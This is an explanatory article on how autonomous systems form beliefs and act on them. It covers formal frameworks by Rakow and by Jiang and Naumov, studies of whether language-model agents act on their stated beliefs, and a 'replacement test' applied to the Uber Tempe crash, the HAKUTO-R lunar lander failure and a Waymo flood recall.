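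Jiang and Naumov give nine axioms and two rules of inference. They prove that the resulting system is sound, meaning that it yields only formulas that are true in every state of every game of this kind, and complete, meaning that it yields all such formulas. Under one axiom, a belief that rests on no trust is true, which makes it knowledge. Under another, data inform a doxastic strategy if and only if they inform the belief that such a strategy exists.

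Under a third axiom, monotonicity, a system that trusts more data never loses a belief or a strategy. This is a problem if a car trusts both its radar and its lidar and the two contradict each other. No state then exists in which both are trustworthy, so every condition holds vacuously "in all such states". The car therefore has a doxastic strategy for anything, including the safe turn. This conclusion does follow from trusting both sensors, but the logic doesn't determine which data the car should trust.

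Both frameworks assume that an agent has a definite set of alternatives against which its action can be checked. They differ in how good a strategy must be. Jiang and Naumov's doxastic strategy must achieve its goal in every state that fits the trusted data. Rakow's Ego only needs the best strategy available, which against a slow car is to miss the turn safely. Jiang and Naumov's strategies also consist of a single move and belong to groups of actors. These actors hold no beliefs of their own, since beliefs in this framework come from the data.

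### What language models state and what they choose

Engineers can deliberately build an Ego that acts against its beliefs, but language-model agents may act against theirs without anyone intending it. In such an agent, a language model repeatedly reads a description of its situation, often writes out its reasoning, and names the next action. Researchers can compare the reasoning with the action.

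*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied the *knowing-doing gap*, a model's failure to act effectively on what it knows. The tasks were noughts and crosses and several kinds of bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. An agent with the gap might correctly work out that it should try an untested option, but then choose the one that has given the best payoff so far. The paper also studied two other failures, greediness, or settling too early on the option that looks best, and a bias towards actions that occur frequently.

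Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the models further on reasoning the models had written. The models explored more, and the gap narrowed. So the models could already produce the correct reasoning, and part of their problem was that they did not reliably act on it. The patched Ego is the reverse case, because it acts correctly despite a wrong belief.

A mismatch between a model's written statement and its action doesn't prove that it acted against its belief, because the statement may misreport the belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) cite studies, including one by Pal and colleagues (2025), that find models' stated beliefs and actions inconsistent. But they point out that people, too, are imprecise when they turn a vague belief into a number or a bet. They therefore treat the belief as a hidden quantity that every answer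 reveals imperfectly, and test whether one such quantity explains all the answers.

The tests covered three kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each of 500 cases per field, Smolin and Wilder asked a model 16 different questions. Some asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out of the game. From the answers they inferred a degree of belief z between 0 and 1. The probability that the model takes a given action then follows the formula

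log-odds of the action = α + β · (log-odds of z)

where α and β are constants for each question. If β is large, the model acts almost as if it had a threshold, taking the action whenever z exceeds it.

Smolin and Wilder then inferred z from only the probability questions and used it to predict the decisions. They also inferred z from only the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, and the scores broadly rose with general capability. Adding a second hidden quantity or using a more flexible formula did not detectably improve the predictions.

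In a harder test, the researchers described the same decision as a probability threshold, as the relative harm of two kinds of error, and as a bet. A threshold of one third, for example, is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to a bet at odds of 2:1. They fitted the formula to two of the descriptions and used it to predict choices under the third. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate even in a field the formula had never been fitted to. For weaker models, the predictions became considerably worse. A weak model might estimate the probability of an event at 60 per cent and still refuse a 2:1 bet on it.

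These results are evidence against a general claim that language models don't act on their beliefs. They don't refute the findings of Schmied and colleagues, whose agents had to explore over many rounds. Smolin and Wilder asked for single decisions on a question with two possible answers, which required no exploration.

High scores also don't establish that a model acts *sensibly* on its belief. For example, if z is the patched Ego's belief that Other is fast, Ego turns when z is low and drives straight on when z is high. The formula fits this perfectly with a negative β, so Ego would get a top score for predictability while doing the opposite of what makes sense given its belief. To detect the patch, a researcher would have to check the sign of β and the position of the threshold against Ego's goals. Even then, a critic who reasons like Dennett could conclude that the researcher had measured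 the wrong belief.

It is also unclear whose belief z is. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then continued its reasoning from that point several times independently and compared the beliefs. They found that a model's belief can change considerably as it reasons. It may therefore be more accurate to ascribe a belief to one conversation than to the model, much as Ego's belief belongs to one moment of one manoeuvre.

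### The Belief-State Engine

Designers could also keep the belief outside the language model. In *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), a separate program updates the belief using Bayes' theorem after every action and observation. The program gives the language model a list of possible states with their probabilities, but not the record of what has happened so far. At each step the model starts afresh, reads the current list and selects an action.

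Without the engine, a language model may respond to the wording or order of its record, so two records that support the same belief can lead it to different actions. The engine limits the model to responding to the probabilities, so the agent follows a belief-based strategy by construction. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the combination of model and engine is a proper strategy for the underlying POMDP, and that its value is the same whether one calculates it from histories or from beliefs.

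The proof doesn't establish that the language model chooses well. The engine satisfies the first clause of Rakow's definition, but satisfying the second is left to the model. The paper's discussion of limits states that the model's choices need not be optimal, although the abstract claims the "optimality guarantees" of classical theory. The proof's guarantee no longer holds if the model sees the raw record, and it applies to the real environment only if the engine's probabilities for transitions and observations are right.

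Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the engine with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, on two tasks. The first is a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening loses the agent 1 point and correctly indicates which door the tiger is behind 85 per cent of the time. Opening the safe door gains 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. In the second task, the agent scans six computers, each of which may be vulnerable, and tries to break into them. They compared the engine with an agent that saw only the latest observation and another that kept a summary of its belief in words.

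| | Latest observation only | Belief in words | Belief-State Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger: safe door opened | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Tiger: mean points (95% interval) | −12.00 (−25.75 to 1.75) | −12.00 (−25.75 to 1.75) | 3.06 (−4.41 to 8.24) |
| Computers: mean points (95% interval) | −5.40 (−17.4 to 7.0) | 7.87 (−5.2 to 21.1) | −2.80 (−16.0 to 10.7) |

In the tiger task, both comparison agents opened a door after a single sound. Opening at 85 per cent certainty loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 · 10 − 0.15 · 100 = −6.5). The agent with the engine listened 1.45 more times on average. It was instructed to maximise the expected immediate reward, so it should have kept listening, at −1 point each time, until opening a door was worth more. Two sounds from the same side raise the probability to 0.97 and the expected value of opening to +6.7. GPT-4o came close to the results of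 an agent that followed the instruction exactly, which would listen about 1.7 more times and find the safe door in 97 per cent of cases.

A program with one line of arithmetic would have done the same, so the tiger task shows little about what the language model contributes. The paper's design includes two classical planning methods that could have provided this comparison, but Chattopadhayay and Halder didn't run them. The abstract lists six comparison methods, ten variations of the engine and a repetition with an openly available model. In the body of the paper, they acknowledge that they ran two comparison methods, three variations and no repetition because of the price of using GPT-4o.

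The numbers are also less stable than the table suggests. Chattopadhayay and Halder write that the engine's interval in the tiger task is the only one to exclude zero, but it runs from −4.41 to 8.24, which includes zero. When they ran the same configuration again on 25 episodes, the engine found the safe door in 84 per cent of episodes, compared with 95 per cent before. A variation without a step that has no effect in this task scored 92 per cent, so differences of this size can arise by chance.

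The first task was a weak test of the agent that kept its belief in words, because its recorded belief was 50–50 throughout and the researchers entered 50–50 whenever they couldn't read a probability from its summary. The agent may have tracked its belief badly, or it may not have written down a usable one before it opened the door. In the second task, its beliefs were closer to the truth than those of the agent with the engine, and it scored more points, though the intervals for the scores overlap widely. The researchers nevertheless claim in the abstract that the engine improved both scores and beliefs in both tasks. The agent with the engine did react more consistently to different records that support the same belief.

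That consistency has a drawback if the engine's model of the sensor is wrong. Suppose Ego used such an engine, set to treat the crossed colour sensor as right 85 per cent of the time. After two blue readings, the language model would receive "slow: 0.97, fast: 0.03" and drive straight on past a fast car. It would have no readings that might reveal a fault, and the engine raises an alarm only when an observation has probability zero. Chattopadhayay and Halder suggest treating doubtful features of the model as part of the hidden state, so that the engine would also track the probability that the wires are crossed. An operator can at least read the exact belief behind each action and tell whether a wrong action came from the belief or from how the language model used it.

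## Which false beliefs lead to wrong actions

When Ego mistakes a slow car for a fast one, the mistake may or may not cause a collision. Ego corrects it before deciding about the turn if it has the original colour sensor, but if the wires are permanently crossed, it never corrects the mistake and turns into Other's path. Designers can't eliminate every false belief, so they need a way to find the ones that lead to wrong actions.

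### The replacement test

The *replacement test* checks whether a false belief is harmful at one moment when a system has to act. The tester replaces the false belief with the truth, leaves the system's goals and options unchanged, and works out the best action again. If the action the system took is still among the best, the false belief was harmless at that moment. Otherwise it was harmful. At design time, the truth is whatever holds in the design-time world. After an accident, it is whatever the investigators have established.

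| Sensor and car | Ego at | Ego believes | Best action by the belief | Best action by the truth | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sensor, Other slow | x = 1 | fast | forward | forward | harmless |
| Crossed wires, Other slow | x = 2 | fast | turn | straight on | harmful |
| Crossed wires, Other fast | x = 2 | slow | straight on | turn | harmful |

The first two rows show the same mistake about the same car. The mistake does no harm at x = 1, where Ego can only drive forward, but it does one step later, where Ego has a choice.

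In the first row, Ego plans to turn when it should plan to drive past the junction. The test doesn't count this error because a plan has no effect on the road until Ego acts on it. But if Ego switched on its indicator as soon as it planned a turn, that would be an action too. The false belief would then be harmful at x = 1, since other drivers might react to a turn that Ego never makes.

The test does not measure how much harm an error does. Under the invented utilities from earlier (+1 for a safe turn, −100 for a collision, 0 for driving straight), the error in the second row loses Ego 100 points and the error in the third row loses only 1.

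If a belief consists of probabilities, the size of its error is a poor guide to the harm it causes. Suppose again that Ego's sensor is right 80 per cent of the time because one sensor in five has crossed wires, but Ego treats the readings as independent. After three red readings, Ego estimates the probability of a fast car at 0.985, instead of the correct 0.8. This large error is harmless, because Ego turns only above 0.990. A fourth red reading raises the estimate to 0.996, which adds only 0.011 to the error but makes Ego turn, with an expected loss of 19.2 points.

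### Two errors that cancel out

In 2023, Rakow gave an example in which Ego is wrong about Other's colour throughout and still does as well as if it knew the truth. The wires are permanently crossed and Ego believes the readings, so it takes a slow blue car for a red one. But its alternative realities are also wrong about what red means. In them, the best strategy when a red car approaches is to drive straight on, as if red cars were the slow ones. Ego therefore drives straight on, which is correct. (Rakow's description is not quite consistent. She writes that Ego has the colour wrong all the time, but also that it starts out believing in a red car in both cases, which would be correct when Other is fast.)

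Ego can form such beliefs only if its designers have not built in the rule that red cars are fast. This Ego follows its own simulation, unlike the one with the engineer's patch, so it meets Rakow's standard for an optimal autonomous-decisive system.

The replacement test gives different results depending on how much of the belief the tester replaces. This is the case of a slow blue car, with Ego at the junction:

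| Replaced with the truth | Ego then believes | Best action by that belief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | the car is red, and red cars are slow | straight on | no collision |
| the colour | the car is blue, and blue cars are fast | turn | collision |
| the rule about colours | the car is red, and red cars are fast | turn | collision |
| both | the car is blue, and blue cars are slow | straight on | no collision |

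Correcting the whole belief leaves the action unchanged, so the belief as a whole is harmless. But correcting only one of its two errors leads to a collision. A tester should therefore correct the whole belief first, then each part separately, to find out which errors depend on each other.

### Is success all that a belief needs?

Rakow sees an advantage in this freedom. A system that needs to represent only what matters for its goals can store its beliefs compactly. She also has a more ordinary example, in which an engineer decides that a car may mistake a giant flower pot for a litter bin. She does not set out a general argument, but her standard of success suggests this one:

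1. A safety-critical system forms beliefs in order to reach its goals.
2. Its resources are finite, so its beliefs always leave out or distort something.
3. If replacing a belief with the truth would not improve any action, a truer belief would take up resources without bringing the system closer to its goals.
4. Therefore, a belief is good enough if the system does as well with it as it would with the truth.

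The conclusion depends on the goals staying the same. If Ego witnesses an accident and has to report the other car's colour, the Ego with the two errors reports a blue car as red. Rakow writes that a safety-critical system must be able to change its goals suddenly and make a new plan, and that its old beliefs may be unsuitable for the new goals.

Like the engineer's patch, these beliefs can also fail when the world changes. Once a mechanic repairs the wires, Ego mistakes a slow blue car for a fast one. Ego could also cause a collision by trusting a truthful message from Other that it is blue, because the message corrects only one of Ego's two errors. The car that mistakes a flower pot for a litter bin doesn't have this problem, because it would steer around either object.

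A false belief that leads to a successful action can also mislead anyone who reads it as an explanation. Rakow writes that the past, present and futures in a system's belief explain its decisions. An investigator might read in Ego's log that a red car was approaching and that a turn would have caused a collision. This correctly explains why the program drove straight on. But an investigator who knew that red cars are fast would conclude that the simulation was broken, and might never check the sensor.

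Rakow answers that designers can use the knowledge base to make beliefs match the world more closely than the goals require. If they also added the repaired sensor, the truthful message and the extra goal to the design-time model, the Ego with two errors would no longer count as optimal. This answers the objections for every change the designers foresee. For unforeseen changes, the argument is much more convincing for irrelevant details such as the flower pot than for errors that are harmless only because another error offsets them.

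### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The ride-hailing company had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed the system's computations in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

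The system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. Several assumptions went into these predictions:

- When an object's class changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions.
- An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the system treated it as standing still.
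- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The system could still predict from her speed that she would cross, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

It never did classify her as one. The table shows what it computed instead.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | standing still, outside the car's path |
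| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

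The sensors detected her early enough, and the system reported no sensor failure during the trip. But it kept treating her as a new object with no history, so it believed she was standing still or moving along the next lane. The car acted on that belief and drove on at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h).

The system misclassified the woman throughout, but the harmful error was about her path. If it had changed her class to "pedestrian" instead of "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, its rules would have left it with no earlier positions and no goal for her, so it would probably still have predicted that she was standing still. If it had believed that she was walking into its lane, the best action would have been to brake, and it had room to stop. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. By a simple calculation from Uber's braking limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop, so it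 could have started braking as late as a little over two seconds before impact and still stopped in time.

Uber made a similar comparison after the crash, telling the NTSB that its new software would have identified the pedestrian and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). This is the company's own claim, and the new software differed in more than one respect, so the comparison doesn't show which change would have made the difference.

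At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system correctly predicted that the pedestrian would be in the car's lane. It still classed her as a bicycle, but this error was now harmless, because the car should brake for a bicycle too. The remaining fault was in the system's response. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. During the delay, the system rechecked the hazard, and the human operator was supposed to take over, although no alert told her to. After the delay, the design permitted hard braking only if this would prevent the collision altogether. By then braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 39 miles per hour.

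Volvo's emergency brake, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving, might have made up for the late prediction. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The brake came on 1.4 seconds before impact and prevented the collision in 17 variations. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The false belief and the weak response could kill someone because the operator, who was the last safeguard, wasn't watching the road.

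### The lunar lander that rejected its altimeter

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its HAKUTO-R spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. The lander began its descent from an altitude of about 100 kilometres. By the scheduled landing time, it had slowed to less than one metre per second, as planned, but it was still about five kilometres above the ground.

On the way to its landing site, the lander had flown over a cliff about three kilometres high. According to Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, this was the rim of the Atlas crater, and the laser rangefinder correctly reported the sudden change in altitude. ispace (2023) describes how the software responded, which can be traced in four steps:

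- **Observation:** the measured altitude rises sharply as the ground drops away.
- **Assumption:** a reading that differs greatly from the lander's own estimate comes from a faulty sensor.
- **Belief:** the altitude is zero at the end of the planned descent.
- **Action:** the lander keeps descending at touchdown speed.

Replacing the false altitude with the true one changes the best action. Five kilometres up, the lander should have continued its main descent and saved the slow final approach for the last stretch. At less than one metre per second, covering that distance would take more than 80 minutes, longer than the whole planned descent. The lander ran out of fuel and is thought to have fallen the rest of the way.

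The company had included the filter on purpose, to keep the lander stable if the altimeter failed. It changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations didn't adequately cover the terrain on the new route. On a route without a high cliff, a sudden three-kilometre jump in altitude would have been good evidence of a broken sensor. (The company's account doesn't explain why a three-kilometre cliff led to a five-kilometre error. Once the software had shut out the altimeter, other errors in the estimate could have grown without correction.)

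### Waymo's recall over flooded roads

In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis because their software might let them drive onto flooded roads, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo car had driven at reduced speed into an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, ABC7 News reported in *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026).

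According to recall documents quoted by ABC7 News, on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". So the car observes water on the road, believes the lane may be impassable, and slows down. It could be assuming that the water is probably shallow enough to drive through, or that slowing down is a sufficient response on a fast road.

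The replacement test would separate these two explanations. If certainty that the lane was impassable would have made the car stop, its imprecise belief was to blame. If the car would still only have slowed down, a better belief would not have helped, and engineers need to change the response. The wording slightly favours the second explanation, because it ties the fault to the road's speed limit, which doesn't affect the depth of the water. However, a faster car also has less time to judge the depth.

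Waymo made its first operational changes on the day of the incident. By 12 May, it had tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). These measures help under either explanation because they keep the cars away from floods.

### Comparing predictions with readings

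A system has no access to the truth while it is operating, so it can't run the replacement test on itself. It can, however, predict its next sensor reading from its present belief and check whether the prediction comes true. For a measured quantity such as altitude, a common check is

d = |z − p| / √(σₚ² + σₛ²)

Here z is the reading, p is the prediction, and σₚ and σₛ are the standard deviations of the prediction's error and the sensor's error. Ordinary errors can explain a small d. If d is above a set limit, often about 3, something is probably wrong with the sensor, the prediction or the assumptions behind them.

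The monitoring that Rakow recommends would miss the crossed wires but raise an alarm in the slow case with the original sensor, where Ego's false belief did no harm. In that case, Ego expects a second red reading and gets a blue one.

Monitoring also gives designers a reason to reject some beliefs that lead to success. In Rakow's example of the two errors that cancel out, Ego's belief changes rather abruptly from one step to the next. A monitor could not distinguish this jump from a sign of failure, so the designers would have to ignore its alarms or switch it off.

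In Tempe, the system repeatedly predicted a stationary object where the pedestrian was walking. To detect this error, it needed to compare her position with her earlier ones. But it stopped using those whenever it reclassified her, so it lost the evidence that its predictions were wrong.

The lunar lander's software did compare its predictions with its readings, but it rejected a correct altitude reading. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the designers' assumptions about terrain can cause this. Suppose the predicted altitude has a standard deviation of 100 metres and the altimeter reading has one of 10 metres. A difference of 3,000 metres then gives a d of about 30, far above the limit. If the designers also allow for terrain that varies with a standard deviation of 2,000 metres, d falls to 1.5 and the software accepts the same reading.

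A large d also doesn't show which side is wrong. A Bayesian calculation would compare how likely the possible causes are. If the chance of a broken altimeter is one in a thousand and the chance of an unexpected three-kilometre drop is one in a million, the odds favour a broken altimeter by 1,000:1, assuming both would explain the reading equally well. On a route that crosses a known cliff, the drop is certain and the odds are reversed. The designers could have supplied the cliff's location from a map.

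Even with poor initial odds, a system can recover if it keeps checking the readings it has rejected. Suppose each reading from a broken altimeter has a one-in-ten chance of fitting both the previous reading and the lander's motion, while a working altimeter's readings always fit. If the errors are independent, three fitting readings reduce the odds against the altimeter from 1,000:1 to 1:1, and further ones favour it. This check would not detect an altimeter that always adds five kilometres, because its readings would also fit the motion. The lander's software could not recover this way because it ignored the altimeter from then on, much like a Bayesian system that cannot raise a probability it has set to zero.

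### Tolerance and stability

Since some errors are harmless, designers would like to know in advance how much error a belief formation can tolerate. Rakow raises several questions of this kind but leaves the criteria to future work:

| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Misclassification | What rate of misclassified objects can the system tolerate? |
| Measurement | How much may the measured values fluctuate? |
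| Timing | How much may the timing vary? |
| Separation of readings | Can the system succeed if readings from different groups of sensors have to be a certain time apart? |
| Stability | Does the system replan rarely, and early enough? |
| Change of domain | How far may the real world differ from the design-time world? |

Separating the readings matters when groups of sensors share resources and can't all deliver data at once. As early as 2022, Rakow planned to specify when a domain differs too much from the designers' model for the system to decide on its own.

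The example of the two cars shows that a useful criterion would have to specify when errors may occur as well as how often. Ego gets two colour readings before it decides about the turn. It acts correctly if only the first is wrong but wrongly if only the second is, although half of its readings are wrong in both cases.

How much change in the world Ego can tolerate also depends on Other's speed. Ego's sensor works when Other is less than two tiles away, and a slow Other is one tile away when Ego has to decide. If the sensor's range shrank by one tile, it would show red for the slow car and Ego would turn into its path. If Other is fast, the cars are level at that moment, so the same loss of range does no harm. The designers would have to use the lower tolerance, which is less than one tile.

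Stability is harder to define, because a belief can change too easily or not easily enough. In Tempe, the system changed its classification of the pedestrian at least seven times in under five seconds, and each time it discarded what it had recorded about her movement. But if it had kept its first classification, it would have treated her as a vehicle until the crash, and probably predicted that she would travel along the next lane. The lander's filter was meant to keep the system stable, but it prevented every later reading from correcting a false altitude. A stability criterion therefore has to distinguish between the parts of a belief. After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it could reclassify an object without discarding the object's earlier positions.

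## Checking at design time whether sufficient beliefs can be formed

A system may act wrongly because its software forms beliefs badly, or because it lacks information that no software could make up for. Better software fixes the first problem, but the second may need another sensor, so designers would like to know which one they have before they build the car. According to a theorem that Rakow published in 2022, this question is *decidable*, meaning that a program can answer it correctly in every case and always finishes. The program needs five inputs:

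- the design-time world
- the list of goals
- the observations that Ego can make
- the knowledge base that Ego holds at each state
- the finite set of beliefs that Ego can represent

It finds out whether any knowledge-consistent belief formation would make Ego autonomous-decisive, and constructs one if it exists.

### The construction

A belief formation gives a belief for every history, just as a strategy gives an action. Rakow can therefore treat belief formation as a strategy in a game and search for it with existing methods.

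1. **Find the best actions for each belief.** As described earlier, the program finds how far down the goal list a strategy can guarantee to get across all the belief's realities, and keeps the actions that preserve this level.
2. **Remove unjustified moves.** At each state of the design-time world, the program considers only beliefs that satisfy the knowledge base there. If a move is not a best action in any of them, the program redirects its arrow to the dead-end state.
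3. **Compute the benchmark.** In the original design-time world, the program finds how far down the list a strategy can get if it uses Ego's observations (in the 2022 version) or every fact (in the 2023 version).
4. **Solve the game.** In the reduced world, the program looks for a strategy that uses only Ego's observations and reaches the benchmark. In the 2023 version, Ego picks a belief at each step instead of an action, and the belief's best actions determine where the game goes next.
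5. **Read off the belief formation.** The winning strategy assigns a belief to every history of observations. If there is no winning strategy, the answer is no.

### Running it on the two cars

Suppose Ego has its original colour sensor, which swaps red and blue only at a distance, and the five hard beliefs from earlier. Its third goal is the revised one, "if Other is fast, Ego eventually turns". To keep the example short, the knowledge base also contains Ego's present position. The first step then gives these results:

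| Ego at | Ego believes that Other is | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | fast | forward |
| (1, 1) | slow | forward |
| (1, 1) | slow or fast | forward |
| (2, 1) | fast | turn |
| (2, 1) | slow | straight on |
| (2, 1) | slow or fast | none |

The last belief has no best action because a simulated Ego can achieve all three goals if it sees Other's type, but not if it always turns or always drives straight on.

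The second step doesn't remove any move that Ego needs. At (2, 1), believing the car is fast justifies turning, and believing it is slow justifies driving on. The knowledge base permits either belief whichever car is coming, because beliefs don't have to agree with the readings. The benchmark is all three goals, because the two types of car produce different readings.

In the game, Ego has to pick "slow" after the readings "red, blue" and "fast" after "blue, red". At the start, it can pick any of the three beliefs after either reading, because all of them justify driving forward. Therefore, 3 × 3 = 9 belief formations pass the check up to the decision about the turn. Ego uses one of them in the running example, where it gets Other's type wrong at first. With another, Ego is right from the start, as if it knew about the fault. The construction does not rank one above the other.

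The answer becomes no if the wires are permanently crossed and the knowledge base requires every belief to agree with the latest reading. When Other is slow, Ego may then only believe that it is fast, so the second step removes the arrow for driving straight on. That leaves only the turn into Other's path, which falls short of the benchmark. The designers can repair the sensor, drop the rule about red cars, or drop the requirement that beliefs agree with the readings.

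Rakow adds that Ego can always form sufficient beliefs if it can observe everything, its beliefs can mirror the design-time world exactly, and its knowledge base contains nothing false.

### Gaps in the proofs, and the cost

The published proofs are sketches, and the 2022 version has a gap. Its program first picks an action for each history and then looks for a belief that justifies the action. Suppose Ego needs a filling station and a sign shows which side it is on, but Ego can represent only the belief that there is a station on each side. This belief justifies turning either way. The program finds the strategy "follow the sign", assigns the same belief to both possible signs, and returns "yes". But a belief-based strategy receives only the belief, so it cannot turn left for one sign and right for the other.

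The 2023 version avoids this mistake. If Ego picks a belief with two best actions, the game can continue with either, so both must succeed. This is stricter than the theorem requires. If the real station is always on the left, an Ego that turns left whenever two actions tie would succeed, but the program returns no. Designers could fix this by also trying every tie-breaking rule that depends only on the present belief. There are finitely many such rules, so the question stays decidable.

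A belief formation may use the current knowledge base as well as the history, but the strategy in the game uses only the observations, so it can miss messages from trusted sources. For example, if a control centre's report that Other is slow entered only the knowledge base, the program could not use it to tell the two cars apart. Designers should therefore also list the arrival of each message as an observation.

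The theorem guarantees that the program finishes, but it may take a long time. Each search for a strategy can take doubly exponential time, and the program must run many searches. With three goals and two actions, the first step takes up to five searches per belief, or 30 for the six beliefs in the table. For the nearly 17 million beliefs that Ego could form from its 24 starting situations, it could take more than 80 million searches. Rakow's 2022 paper reports no implementation. She recommends the method for early design, when models are still simple and engineers are choosing sensors.

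### What is relevant to Ego

In 2023, Rakow used the check to define which information a system needs. She considers combinations of knowledge, observations and possible beliefs. A combination is sufficient if some belief formation makes Ego as successful as a system that knows every fact. It is *weakly relevant* if it is sufficient but would not be if anything were dropped from it. Several combinations may be weakly relevant. If the knowledge and possible beliefs are fixed and only one choice of observations makes the combination weakly relevant, Rakow calls those observations *relevant*. She defines relevant knowledge and relevant beliefs in the same way.

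The idea resembles a definition from library research that she also discusses. In 1971, the information scientist William Cooper defined a sentence as relevant to a conclusion if it belongs to a minimal set of premises from which the conclusion follows.

In Rakow's example, a car has to work out its past average acceleration. It can observe its position, its speed and the time, but its position readings are wrong when it rains. Speed and time are a minimal sufficient set, because together they are enough and neither can be dropped. All three observations together are sufficient but not minimal. Position and time are not sufficient in the rain, but if the car knows that it will not rain, they become a second minimal set.

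The two cars show a similar trade-off between sensors and knowledge. Suppose Ego knows where it started and where the junction is, and keeps every reality that fits its hard beliefs, its latest colour reading and all its distance readings.

| Working sensor | Further hard beliefs | Belief at (2, 1) | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour | none | slow or fast | no |
| colour | red cars are fast and blue cars slow; Other started at x = 4 | the correct type | yes |
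| distance | none | the correct type | yes |

A distance reading at (2, 1) differs for the two types (x = 3 or x = 2), so Ego no longer needs the colour or the rule about red cars. Ego also doesn't need to be told where Other started. With the colour sensor, the starting position matters because a fast car from x = 5 would reach the junction in the same step as Ego.

However, the formal definition doesn't capture this trade-off, because it leaves the choice of belief formation open. A knowledge base only restricts which beliefs Ego may hold. A belief formation can assign "slow" to the readings "red, blue" whether or not the knowledge base contains a rule about colours. Removing hard beliefs therefore never makes a sufficient combination insufficient, and the smallest sufficient combinations contain no knowledge. The rain example has the same problem. If it can rain in the design-time world,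 believing that it can't doesn't correct the position readings. If it can't rain, the designers can choose a belief formation that relies on those readings without adding a hard belief. In 2022, Rakow planned to study the trade-off for a *given* belief formation, as in the table, and the trade-off seems to depend on fixing the belief formation in this way.

Taken literally, the definition means Ego needs only one yes-or-no observation, such as "the sensor shows red" or "Other is at x = 3", and two beliefs, one that justifies turning and one that justifies driving forward. Ego could hold the second belief at every step except the turn. Such beliefs are hardly more than labels for actions. With the original third goal, Ego would need no sensor, because never turning does as well as the best strategy. Designers who want beliefs that describe the road should treat the knowledge base as a requirement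 and keep it when they decide what to drop.

Testing whether a combination of observations is minimal can take fewer checks than in Rakow's proof. She checks every smaller combination, and 20 observations have over a million subsets. But under the 2023 benchmark, an extra observation never does harm, since a belief formation can ignore it. If removing any single observation makes Ego fail, removing several does too, so 20 checks are enough.

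### From the model to the road

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress that formal guarantees apply to the model, not to the actual system. They describe a self-driving car with three parts that each make sense separately. A planner draws a path with a sharp turn, a controller limits how quickly the car can steer at low speed, and a safety system brakes when the car strays from its path near an obstacle. Because of the steering limit, the car can't follow the turn, so it strays. The safety system then brakes, which tightens the limit further, and the car may get stuck in the middle of a junction. A design-time world in which Ego turns by moving one tile has no steering limit, so the check can't detect this failure.

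Designers may wrongly conclude that Ego can form sufficient beliefs if their design-time model leaves out something that can happen on the road, such as rain. They may also wrongly conclude that it cannot if Ego fails only in situations that could never occur, such as those involving cars faster than any real car.

Belief formation can use the whole history even if Ego can represent only two beliefs, so a finite set of beliefs is less restrictive than it seems. The size of the set is the greater problem. Rakow assumes that all measurements are rounded to finitely many values. If a model records another car's position as one of 2,000 values and its speed as one of 100, one car has 200,000 possible states and three cars together have 8 × 10¹⁵. These counts don't yet include the sets of states that Ego might consider. Rakow's examples are all far smaller.

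Once engineers have written a belief formation, they can test it instead of searching for one. Rakow shows that this test is decidable if finitely many rules define the belief formation, each a pattern that histories may match. For the original sensor, the patterns "the latest reading is red" and "the latest reading is blue" would be enough. The program combines the rules with the design-time world, lets Ego take any action that its belief justifies, and checks whether Ego always reaches the benchmark.

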